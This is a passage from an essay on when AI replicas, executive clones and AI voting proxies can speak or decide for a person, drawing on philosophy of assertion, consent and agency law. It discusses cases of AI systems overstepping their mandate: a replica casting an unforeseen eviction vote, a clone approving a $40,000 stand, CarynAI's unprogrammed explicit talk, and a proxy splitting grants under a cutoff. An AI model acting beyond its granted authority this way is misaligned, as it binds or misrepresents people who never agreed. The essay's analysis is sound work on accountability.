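Spokespeople often have some freedom in what they say. Ludwig thinks the principal then answers for the gist, while the details are the spokesperson's own. The principal can disavow, or later endorse, details he never intended and anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's instructions. If he knows about such remarks and has had the chance to object but says nothing, people may reasonably assume he agrees.

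This arrangement suits a replica that explains views Ines has already expressed, but it is much less suitable for one that works out new views, because Ludwig's spokesperson learns the principal's position before choosing how to present it. If Ines has no position on the sale, she can't have authorised the gist of what the replica says about it. Checking afterwards is also harder with a replica, which could answer a hundred people in an afternoon. Ines may know that these conversations took place without having read them, so her silence is weak evidence that she agrees with what the replica said.

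Philosophers disagree about whether machines can assert anything themselves. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that to assert something, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things and must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. They conclude that a language model trained for correctness may meet the first condition but fails the second. They also note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. On that view, Ines could make an assertion through a replica even though the replica was not making one itself.

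In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the listener's side. They argue that a machine's statements can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. The reporter who prints the replica's comment holds Ines responsible in this way.

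Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that treating a chatbot as its owner's proxy solves the problem. When someone makes a statement, the listener gains a claim against that speaker, such as a claim to an explanation if the statement turns out to be false. Löhr argues that people cannot make sense of talking to a chatbot without directing such claims at it. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. His objection is probably weaker for a replica of a living person than for a general chatbot, because the reporter who reads "I oppose the sale" over Ines's name expects Ines to stand by it and would telephone her if it proved wrong. But if she never authorised the statement, the reporter has a claim only against whoever ran the replica.

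### Consent that might rescue the argument

Defenders of the prediction argument can try to supply the authorisation it lacks by appealing to hypothetical consent: Ines would have agreed to let the replica vote if the chair had asked her. People accept this reasoning when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. In that case the surgeon cannot ask, the patient may die if he waits, and somebody has to choose. The fact that the patient would have agreed then helps to justify the operation, even though she did not actually agree. It would not justify operating if she were going to wake up in an hour and could safely wait.

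The cooperative can wait until Sunday. Even if it couldn't, it is normal for a vote to go uncast, and the meeting can go ahead without it. Relying on hypothetical consent can also be circular. The best evidence that Ines would have authorised the replica might be the replica's own claim that she would have, and the replica would then be establishing its own authority. The stranger could use the same evidence.

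Consent in advance is a much better reply. People often agree to procedures without knowing the result. Two buyers who want the same flat may toss a coin for it, and businesses sign contracts that send future disputes to an arbitrator. The loser of the toss is bound by the result even though he never chose to lose. If Ines signs a form that lets her replica vote for her, she has performed the missing act, and the replica's vote can bind her the way Tomas's did.

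However, this gives up the original argument. A coin toss binds the two buyers even though it predicts nothing about them. If the replica's output gets its authority from advance consent, accuracy is only Ines's reason for choosing this procedure over another.

Advance consent is hardest to apply to a choice that the person never imagined. Suppose Ines's form lets the replica vote "on any matter" while she is away. She was thinking of bicycle racks, the cleaning contract and perhaps the courtyard. On Thursday someone proposes evicting a family that has not paid its charges since the father lost his job. The replica votes for eviction, although Ines has never had to consider what the cooperative owes a neighbour who can't pay, and nothing in her ten years of email addresses it.

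There is a serious case for counting this vote. The form covers "any matter", which includes matters Ines didn't foresee, and a general authorisation is meant to cover those. If she could reject votes on anything she hadn't foreseen, the other households could never rely on her form, and she could wait to see each result before deciding whether it counted. Tomas would also have had to vote on the eviction without instructions.

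But Tomas could have noticed that the motion was nothing like what they had discussed. He could have abstained, asked for a postponement or tried to imagine what Ines would say to the family. He would also have had to face her afterwards. The replica voted as readily as it would have on a motion about bicycle racks.

The comparison with a coin toss also fails here, because the buyers understand what the coin does even though they don't know how it will land. Ines thought she was authorising a procedure that would produce her own choice. The replica may do that for bicycle racks, but for the eviction it produces something closer to an average person's choice, without signalling the change. Someone can validly consent to a result she doesn't know, but her consent is much weaker when she is mistaken about the procedure. A builder could reduce the problem by telling Ines where the record is thin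 and having the replica abstain or refer the question to her when the record doesn't cover it.

The cooperative may still have to count the vote, since forty households relied on a form that she chose to sign. She would then have to live with a decision that was hers only in a formal sense. In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney describes this as a risk of using any proxy, meaning someone with authority to act for another person. When the proxy's instructions don't cover a situation, the person represented can be responsible for an act she had no direct part in.

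### Danaher and Nyholm's principle

The best-known general test for when it is acceptable to make and use a replica is the "minimally viable permissibility principle", which the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm published in 2024. They wanted five conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. If a digital duplicate, their term for a replica, meets all five, it is permissible to create and use it, but they don't claim that every condition is necessary in every case. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* builds on this test.

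The person being copied must give informed consent to the replica's creation and continuing use. They should know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the replica and veto it before others use it. They can withdraw consent at any time, and the operator must ask again before changing the replica's form or use.

The replica must also have some positive value, for the person or for somebody else. Danaher and Nyholm require very little, so talking to a copy of oneself for amusement would be enough. But it must be a value that others can recognise, so a fraudster's profit doesn't count.

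Transparency means that people know they are dealing with a replica. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a doctor's replica telling a patient that she has cancer. She would probably take the news more seriously if she thought it came from the doctor himself. They extend the condition to the principal, since someone with dementia might not realise that a replica of himself was not him.

The condition on harm requires appropriate steps to reduce risks such as identity theft and misrepresentation. By default, whoever has the most control over the replica's effects is responsible for taking them. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that this condition is the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. A biological duplicate would be easier to contain because it can only be in one place.

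Finally, the situation must not call for the real person. Someone who sends a replica to chat with his wife every evening misses the point of the conversation, which is for him to listen to her himself. Danaher and Nyholm accept that such expectations vary. Paying strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral seems disrespectful in some societies, but it showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan.

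Danaher and Nyholm apply the principle to "DigiDan", a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that researchers built from his work. Dennett agreed to the replica and its proposed uses, the researchers were open about it, and nobody needed him to be there in person. DigiDan therefore satisfies the principle, even though Dennett wanted to outlaw what he called counterfeit people. They add that a permissible replica may still be a bad idea.

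Tech Policy Press calls this kind of ethical discussion indispensable but not sufficient, and recommends combining the conditions with enforceable legal rights and well-designed data systems. The criticism is fair. Danaher and Nyholm themselves note that people often agree to software terms without reading them, and a right to withdraw consent gives people little protection if the company can ignore it.

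The principle also leaves two gaps when a replica is meant to make decisions. It has no separate condition on fidelity, and treats a poor likeness as one of several harms to reduce. More importantly, permission to use a replica is different from power to bind the principal. DigiDan meets all five conditions, but it had no power to sell Dennett's house. The condition about the real person doesn't close this gap, because whether a vote or a medical decision calls for the real person is usually the point in dispute. *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025 version), which seeks an international consensus on the ethics of replicas and has Nyholm as a co-author, already lists medical decision-making among the proposed uses.

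### Candidate conditions for authority

The examples of Ines's two agents and the unforeseen eviction suggest that a replica should meet five conditions before its output counts as its principal's decision: consent, scope, fidelity, disclosure and a working way to object.

The principal must actually give consent, while she is able to decide and understands what the replica does. It is not enough that she would have agreed if asked. She must also agree to let the replica decide for her, not just to let a company build it.

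The scope of a replica's authority is the set of decisions it may make. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) argues that this authority should be tied to a purpose, open to inspection and revocable. In one example, a woman's replica that drafts her emails should not start accepting contracts without separate authorisation. With a narrow scope, the replica also makes fewer choices that the principal never imagined. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) recommends giving replicas of the dead only minimal power to act, even when the person wanted the replica to exist.

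A replica should have to meet a higher standard of fidelity than Tomas, who could bind Ines without being especially faithful to her views. She knew Tomas and could judge the risk for herself. She chooses a replica because it is supposed to answer as she would, and she can't easily see where it doesn't. There should therefore be evidence that it answers as she would on the kinds of decision it is authorized to make, and it should not decide where that evidence is missing. How much accuracy to require is partly for Ines to decide, but other people also have an interest when a mistake would affect them.

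Disclosure means telling other people that they are dealing with a replica and what it is allowed to do. An "AI" label covers only the first. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for other parties to check automatically whether an agent is authorised and under what conditions. With such a check, the chair could have seen on Thursday that Ines's replica had permission only to answer routine messages. The check would show that Ines had given permission, but not whether she understood what she was permitting.

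An objection works only if it reaches someone who can stop the replica before its decision takes effect. Switching the replica off on Sunday is too late for Thursday's vote. The cooperative could treat a replica's vote as provisional until the person it represents has had a few days to confirm or reject it. That would delay the sale for everyone and let Ines change her vote after seeing how the others had voted.

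## Clones of executives and creators, and when others may rely on them

The cooperative could write its own rule for votes cast by replicas, but a company whose chief executive has a clone is already subject to agency law, which determines when one person's words or acts commit another. That depends mainly on what the person represented said or did to make others trust the representative, so anyone who means to rely on a clone needs to know what the company has allowed it to do.

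### What executive clones have been allowed to do

Some clones only deliver a message, without advising or deciding anything. According to SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank had an AI version of himself deliver prepared remarks on an earnings call in 2026. Quartz reports that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, has presented quarterly results through a double that introduced itself as "my AI avatar". If a person approved every line beforehand, these clones are closer to scripted deepfakes than to replicas. Eric Yuan of Zoom used his double for parts of an earnings call and then took the questions himself. This was sensible, because a double that answered an investor's question might have said something nobody at the company had checked.

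Meta's clone of Mark Zuckerberg would hold live conversations with employees. Public accounts of it rely on unnamed sources. *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises an April Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the project said it was at an early stage. According to the report, Meta was training the clone on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and thinking about strategy. Quartz adds that it could give employees feedback, but neither account describes it as having the power to approve anything.

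The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that Meta is also building a separate "CEO agent" to help Zuckerberg find information faster. Because it works as his assistant, nobody else has to decide whether to treat its output as his word.

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, has a clone that advises his employees. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he explains that he first used Claude to build a writing assistant from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. It imitated him so well that he opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try ideas on it before bringing them to him. Allaire still formally makes the decisions, but an employee may drop a proposal after a cool response from the clone, and Allaire won't know that he has in effect rejected it.

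Mark Thomas, the adviser whose replica has "decision rights" up to a threshold, makes the clearest claim that a clone decides. He told IT Brew that he spent five weeks building the replica's guardrails, but he didn't specify the threshold or the kinds of decision it covers. His firm advises on IT governance, so he has a professional interest in showing that a replica can be well governed. He also sees finance and risk chiefs using twins to help them make decisions, but in that role the twins only advise.

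### How one person comes to bind another

American judges often rely for agency law on the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that condenses court decisions into numbered rules. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines actual authority, the power a principal has really granted. An agent has this authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to take that action. He must base that belief on what she has said or done towards him, not just on a hunch that she would be pleased.

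A principal can give an agent actual authority by implication, without stating every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an employer who tells her assistant at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had implied authority to spend the extra money, because the job was urgent and she had given no instructions about cost.

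Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for a principal, provided the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. An agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable belief rather than the third party's. Without apparent authority, a principal could keep the good bargains her agent made and disown the bad ones, and few people would deal with agents.

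In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes two court cases that show how far this protection goes. In the first, the railway company CSX received an email from a man who wanted to buy old railcars for scrap. His address ended in the name of another company, Recovery Express, which had let him use its email system but had never employed him. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough to establish authority, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

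The second case, from 1917, had the opposite outcome. Thomas Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had told its booking agent to promise payment only if the recitals made money. The agent promised unconditional fees instead, and the court ruled that the company had to pay them. The company had put him in a job where people normally agree to such fees, and the singers had no reason to suspect an unusual limit.

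A company can therefore give a clone apparent authority without meaning to, by putting it in a position where people would expect the occupant to have power. The apparent authority can also outlast the real kind. If the company privately withdraws its permission but leaves the clone running under the executive's name, people who haven't heard may still be entitled to rely on it. (Who gets to switch it off is a separate question.)

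If a fraudster instead builds the clone without the executive's involvement, she has said and done nothing to support apparent authority. But under a separate rule in the Restatement, if she knows that suppliers are taking the clone's orders for hers and takes no reasonable steps to warn them, she may be liable to a supplier who justifiably relied on those orders and lost money.

Ratification is a principal's approval, after the event, of an act her agent had no authority to do. As DeMott explains in *Ratification*, it binds her as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. She can ratify by saying so and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's guide *Agentic AI Part II*, also by knowingly accepting the benefits. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a businessman whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He adopted what his software had done by honouring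 those prices, whether or not the law would have forced him to. A shop owner in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* refused to adopt the AI's act, refunding the deposit, cancelling the order and explaining that the code from the AI was not valid.

A principal can ratify an act only if the actor was its agent or claimed to be. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an advertisement that a marketing firm sent by text message without permission. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the firm's act, but the court disagreed because the firm met neither condition. An executive's clone would seldom raise this problem, since it presents itself as speaking for the company.

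### Why the law treats the clone as a tool

These rules assume that the agent is a person, and a clone isn't one. DeMott argues that a computer program cannot be an agent because it can't hold rights or owe duties, and that it is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* adds that a program cannot agree to serve anyone and does not fear being sued, so the usual ways of keeping agents honest don't work on it.

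American legislation on electronic contracts starts from the same idea. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, a contract can arise between two parties' "electronic agents" even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A contract can also arise between an electronic agent and a person. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the rule in almost the same wording.

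The official comments to this Act describe an electronic agent as a tool, so despite its name it is not an agent in the sense used above. They explain that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. For example, if a computer sends a purchase order with its owner's name on it when stock runs low, the order is the owner's act, just as if an employee had typed it with permission.

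The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the terms of the contract and most questions of mistake to other law. Section 14 allows a contract to be formed without human involvement, but it doesn't make everything a program produces a binding promise.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reaches a similar result for different reasons. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot is just part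 of Air Canada's website, for which the airline is responsible.

Moffatt was a small-claims case about careless misinformation, though many writers cite it as if it had made chatbots into legal agents. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer reasonable care and had not taken it, and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not decide that the chatbot had authority or that its answer was a contract. A company could be liable in the same way for a clone that has no power to approve anything, if a customer reasonably believes the clone's false answer and loses money as a result.

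A new California statute also appears to stop companies from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a business site, the court treated an AI agent as a "tool, not a person" under the federal anti-hacking statute. The ruling concerns access to computers rather than contracts. The blogger Alex Goryachev notes that the court sent the case back to the lower court, so the dispute continues.

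*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court let a job applicant pursue the claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the supplier, which can be an agent because it is a company. When a firm rents a clone, the clone's supplier might likewise count as the firm's agent in some circumstances, even though the clone can't.

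The tool theory is harder to apply when the tool does something nobody expected. DeMott thinks this makes no difference, because although an employer can sometimes avoid liability for a worker who went off on business of his own, a program has no business of its own. The comments to the 1999 Act leave the question more open. They are written for machines that work within preset limits, but they note that programs may one day learn and write new instructions for themselves, and that courts may then have to read the definition differently. It is easier to find the owner's intention in a program that reorders paper at a set stock level than to find anyone's intention in a discount that a language model made up halfway through a conversation.

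The company should probably still carry most of this risk, because it put the clone in front of people and can restrict what it does, while the people dealing with the clone can't inspect it. But the tool theory doesn't entitle them to rely on everything a clone tells them. If a typewriter jams and a letter offers a car for $300 instead of $30,000, the buyer should notice, and the ordinary law of mistake may let the seller out of the contract. The same applies when a clone makes an absurdly generous offer.

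So when lawyers talk about the actual or apparent authority of an AI system, they are borrowing terms from agency law. Baker McKenzie would look at the permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave the system, and at how the company presented its authority to others. Blycha and colleagues caution that technical permission does not settle whether the system had legal authority. A log may show that a clone had access to the payments system, but not who was entitled to give it that access, or for what purpose.

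### A clone approves 40,000 dollars

Suppose Ruth Amsel is the chief executive of a garden furniture company, and her clone answers employees' questions on the internal chat. Piotr, who organises the company's trade fair stands, asks it whether to take a larger stand in Cologne for 40,000 dollars. The clone replies, "Yes, book it." Piotr signs a contract with the fair's organiser in the company's name. Ruth later hears about it and thinks the stand is a waste of money.

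The company is the principal here, since the money belongs to it. Piotr is the agent, because he is a person and he signed. The clone is one way the company tells him what it wants, and how far he was entitled to rely on it depends largely on what the company had announced.

Suppose the company had told everybody that the clone may approve spending of up to 50,000 dollars. Piotr would then reasonably believe that the company wants him to book the stand, so he would have actual authority and the contract would bind the company. Ruth's own opinion of the stand would come too late to change this, because the company chose to let staff act on the clone's answers.

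If the announced limit had been 25,000 dollars, Piotr would have had no such authority. The company had already told him how far to trust the clone's messages, and a reasonable employee would go by that limit, even if Piotr could argue that the clone's "yes" was a message from the company, sent through its own tool. He would also lack authority if he had got the approval by falsely telling the clone that the board had agreed, because he couldn't reasonably believe in an approval he knew he had got by lying.

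If the company had announced that employees could use the clone only to rehearse pitches to Ruth, and that nothing it replied would count as her approval, Piotr would have had no actual authority from the clone, however much it sounded like her. He would also have broken his duty to act only within his authority, unless his job already allowed him to spend that much.

The company may still have to pay for the stand. The organiser knows nothing about the clone and is relying on Piotr, whom the company put in charge of trade fairs. If people in that job normally book stands of this size, he had apparent authority, as Edison's booking agent did. The company can discipline Piotr, but it can't use a rule about its internal chat against an organiser who had never heard of the rule.

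A practice-only label can also lose its effect if the company ignores it. Suppose that for six months managers have spent money on the clone's approval, and the finance department has paid every invoice without comment. The company's conduct now contradicts its announcement. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that implied authority may arise when a user repeatedly lets an AI agent do a type of task without stepping in. Piotr could argue that he had implied authority too, because he had watched the company accept these approvals and reasonably concluded that it meant him to act on them.

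The case is hardest if the clone appeared with Ruth's face and name without any announcement from the company. In Piotr's favour, the company put it there, and a chief executive can normally approve a trade-fair stand. He heard "book it" from what the company presented as its chief executive, which gives him a stronger case than CSX had with an email address. Against him, he knew it was software, the sum was large, and he could have sent the real Ruth a one-line message. A court might reasonably decide for either side. His position is much better if he was on a video call and honestly took the clone for Ruth, because he then had no reason to wonder whether a clone could approve the stand.

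The amount would matter too. Few people would blame Piotr for ordering a 40-dollar banner on the clone's word, but most would blame him for buying a factory. Without an announcement, whether it is reasonable to rely on the clone depends on how much is at stake and how easy it is to check.

On Monday Ruth can still choose whether to ratify the contract. She ratifies it if, knowing all the facts, she tells the organiser that the company looks forward to the fair and sends her team to build the stand. If she instead writes at once that Piotr had no authority, she does not ratify it, though the company may still be bound for the reasons above. She can't ratify purchases she doesn't know about, so paying a clone's bills automatically doesn't count as knowingly accepting what it bought.

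The result changes again if the company has connected the clone to Ruth's email and the clone accepts the organiser's offer itself. The organiser is then relying on the clone, not on an employee. Under section 14, the company can't avoid being bound merely because no human read the message. The organiser would still have to show that the acceptance was the company's act, or that the company had given the organiser good reason to think it was. An email account in the chief executive's own name is better evidence than the address in the CSX case, which only suggested some connection with the firm.

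The Act also lets an individual avoid the result of an error she makes while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. A small supplier who typed 4,000 chairs instead of 400 into a chat with Ruth's clone might use this rule. The company can prevent this problem by having the clone send a summary of the order for the supplier to confirm. The rule covers only the individual's mistakes, so if the clone got the number wrong, the general law of mistake would apply.

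Software can also enforce some limits that a human agent can ignore. Piotr could sign for 40,000 dollars although his limit was 25,000. Ruth's company could set its ordering system to reject any order from the clone over 25,000 dollars. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues more broadly that ordinary software controls may restrain an AI system more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person. Such controls wouldn't have helped on the internal chat, because the clone only had to persuade Piotr there.

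### A creator's face and a creator's word

Clones of online creators and celebrities are often made under a licence, which lets someone else use a person's face, voice or name in agreed ways. A mandate is the power to make commitments on that person's behalf. A company with a licence could have a singer's clone greet fans in forty languages, but it would need a mandate before the clone could promise that she will sing at a fan's wedding.

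In 2023 Meta launched chatbots modelled on celebrities including Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and Naomi Osaka, who had licensed their likenesses. According to The Next Web, Meta dropped them the next summer because too few people used them. If the Brady chatbot had offered a user tickets and a seat beside him, Brady would not have owed the user that seat. He could have been bound only if something he himself had said or done led the user to believe the chatbot could make appointments for him, and licensing his likeness is weak evidence that it could.

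The tool theory supports the same conclusion. It attributes a program's output to whoever uses the program, and a company that runs a clone under licence is the user. Looking like Brady does not make the software his tool, so Meta would have been the more natural target for a complaint about the tickets.

A clone can do harm without committing anyone to anything, as CarynAI illustrates. The American influencer Caryn Marjorie launched it in May 2023 with a company called Forever Voices, which marketed it as a virtual girlfriend. Fans paid a dollar a minute to talk to a copy of her voice. Some of the conversations became sexually explicit, and Marjorie said publicly that nobody had programmed it to do that. The fans had acquired no right to her time or companionship, but they were hearing thousands of words in her voice that she would not have chosen. A licence of this kind therefore needs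 to limit what the clone may discuss as well as where the company may use it.

Khaby Lame, one of the most followed people on TikTok, reportedly made a much larger deal in early 2026, covering his business and an AI twin based on his face, voice and behaviour. The reports describe a licence to build and use the twin, but an announced deal is not evidence that a working twin exists. A brand negotiating a sponsorship with such a twin should ask for proof that Lame, or whoever now runs his business, had authorised it to agree to terms. A further problem is who controls a twin after the creator has sold the rights.

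Other creators run their own clones. The start-up Delphi uses a person's material and instructions to make a chatbot that imitates that person in text and voice. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky used it to make Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. He tells some people who want to pitch him or ask for advice to try Lennybot first. The Straits Times' reporter asked it how to launch a peanut brittle business for children, and it replied that her real customers were the parents. Rachitsky has since become an adviser to Delphi, so his enthusiasm isn't impartial.

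When Rachitsky sends people to Lennybot, they can fairly conclude that he is content for them to ask it for advice. If it offered one of them a place on his podcast, that person would have much weaker grounds for relying on the offer, because Rachitsky recommended Lennybot for a different purpose. If he had written "Lennybot handles my bookings", the offer might well bind him.

Paid clones raise the issue in Moffatt. Greg Buzek, who runs a research firm for retailers and hotels, sells conversations with his clone for 30 dollars a month. Subscribers will use its answers in business, so if it misstates his research, they may have a claim for careless misinformation, even though he has probably not authorised it to sign anything. A clear warning could reduce that risk by making it less reasonable to rely on an answer without checking, but it would also make the subscription less attractive.

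### How people treat a clone's answers

Much depends on what people reasonably believe, but there is little evidence of what they do believe, and most of it concerns how they feel about clones. In an informal LinkedIn poll that Carr describes in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, 3% of respondents expected an AI version of their chief executive to make them feel more connected, and 68% expected it to make them feel less connected. The respondents chose to take part, and most had probably never encountered such a clone, so the poll shows little more than that the idea is unpopular with these respondents.

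Quartz cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which only 15% of Americans were willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. The question was about AI bosses in general, and people might feel differently about a copy of a boss they already trust. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Emory asked workers what they wanted from a manager. The workers repeatedly mentioned accuracy and accountability, but they cared more about whether the manager noticed their work.

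Some people offered a clone have asked for the real person instead. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double. "That didn't go very well," he told The Straits Times, because the students wanted to meet him. Yet Lennybot has 100 conversations a day, and Harvard Business School also lets students practise pitches on avatars of its professors. People may accept a clone for practice or a quick answer but still want the real person when part of the purpose is getting to know them.

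None of this shows whether employees would spend money because a clone told them to. They might follow its advice despite disliking it, because ignoring a clone of the chief executive seems risky. Kenny Pyle, a technology analyst at SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow if the clone's advice differs from her manager's. Agency law has no ready answer. An employee with conflicting instructions can hardly be sure what the company wants, so the safe course is to ask. The company should have settled this when it introduced the clone.

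Custom could eventually fill some of this gap. Edison's singers won because everybody in their trade knew how singers were paid, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a chief executive's clone can approve. If companies come to use clones mainly for speeches and practice, courts will be less likely to excuse an employee who relied on one for approval. If many companies let clones sign off expenses, relying on a clone to do so will become more reasonable, even at a company that never meant to give its own clone that power.

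### Duties to disclose an AI

Companies have some legal duties to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The broadest is in the European Union's AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty protects employees who talk to an executive's clone as well as customers. From the same date, anyone who uses AI to produce realistic images, sound or video of an existing person must generally disclose that the result is artificial. This rule covers an avatar that presents quarterly results, even if it answers no questions.

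California's rules are narrower. Since July 2019 the state has banned using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. Ruth's clone on the internal chat would fall outside this law because it isn't used for sales or campaigning. Since 1 January 2026 California has also required operators of companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a social relationship with the user, to identify them as AI if a reasonable person might take them for human. This requirement could cover a service like CarynAI, but it exempts chatbots that a company uses only for its own operations.

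These laws require an AI label, but not a statement of what the AI may approve. Klarna's avatar introduced itself as an avatar, which was enough for people listening to a set of results. Piotr already knew he was talking to software, but he needed to see at the top of the chat whether it could approve spending, and up to what amount.

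## How AI voting proxies work and how their errors add up

If Ruth's clone approves the wrong trade fair stand, her company bears the loss. A wrong vote by an AI proxy also affects other people, because the organisation adds that vote to everybody else's and acts on the total. One replica's vote was enough to stop the courtyard sale. Researchers and developers have proposed proxies for thousands or millions of voters. With that many, whether the proxies' mistakes cancel out can matter more than how often they make them.

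### Proposals for AI voting proxies

The researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. As Gudiño-Rosero explains, parties offer voters bundles of policies. This saves people from studying every policy, but a voter who likes one party's plans for hospitals and another's for taxes has to give up one of them. In an augmented democracy, she would train a software agent on her preferences, and it could take a position on each policy separately.

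Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a similar proxy in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The proxy would learn from a citizen's past votes and her conversations with it, and would consult her only when it couldn't infer what she wanted. They think this help could let voters handle ballots with hundreds of questions. They consider a proxy that casts the votes itself far more speculative. Their most radical suggestion is a legislature in which millions of personal proxies debate and vote on laws.

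Much of the interest in AI voting proxies comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. People who hold a DAO's digital tokens vote on how to run it and spend its money, and those with more tokens usually get more votes. Members face a stream of technical proposals, and *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that turnout is often well below 10%. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed personal AI agents that would vote for members. He sees limited attention as the main weakness of DAOs, but he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. The political scientist Andrew Hall reports in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that the blockchain project NEAR is also working on AI delegates for DAOs.

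Companies have a similar problem with small shareholders, who rarely read the proposals for an annual meeting. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes giving each of them an AI representative that votes according to the shareholder's preferences.

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ also helps with voting on other people's behalf, but it doesn't copy any individual. Asset managers vote for the clients whose money they invest, and many have relied on recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. Walsh (2026), in *New Proxy Advisor Developments*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ would take over this role at JPMorgan, analysing data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and advising the bank's portfolio managers. Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* reports that the bank's own stewardship team makes the decisions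 with help from AI. Proxy IQ is meant to apply the bank's policy, so a vote that a client dislikes doesn't mean it misread her views, though she can still complain about the policy.

NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* reports a speech in which Brian Daly, a director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission speaking only for himself, welcomed AI as an aid to proxy voting. He added that a system that can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement.

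### One vote from start to finish

In *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, a programmer named Kirill sets out the steps a personal proxy would take to vote. He posted it on the forum of Arbitrum, a DAO that runs a network built on Ethereum. He was still asking other members for ideas, so the post offers a design but no results. Suppose a token holder called Dana uses Kirill's delegate, and someone asks the DAO for a $4,000 grant to run a workshop.

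Dana first tells the delegate what she wants by showing it past proposals she liked or disliked and writing a description of her preferences. Kirill planned to start with ten examples in the model's prompt. When another member asked whether ten was enough, he replied that it was a simple start and that training data could come later. Ten examples can fit several interpretations. If Dana rejected three grants because she distrusted the applicants, the model may infer that she dislikes grants.

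Dana may also have a reason not to be frank with her proxy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to model how people strategically reveal their preferences to AI proxies. For example, if members divide points among several projects, Dana might tell her proxy that she cares only about the workshop, because she expects other members' proxies to support the rest. Her proxy would then faithfully follow a false account of her preferences.

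When the grant proposal arrives, the software sends its text to the model, which decides whether the proposal is simple and safe enough for it to vote on. Kirill suggests a cutoff, such as $5,000, below which the member wouldn't bother to vote anyway. A program can easily check this cutoff, but a delegate that approves 100 grants of $4,900 has supported spending $490,000 without exceeding it. Dana would probably also want a limit on the total.

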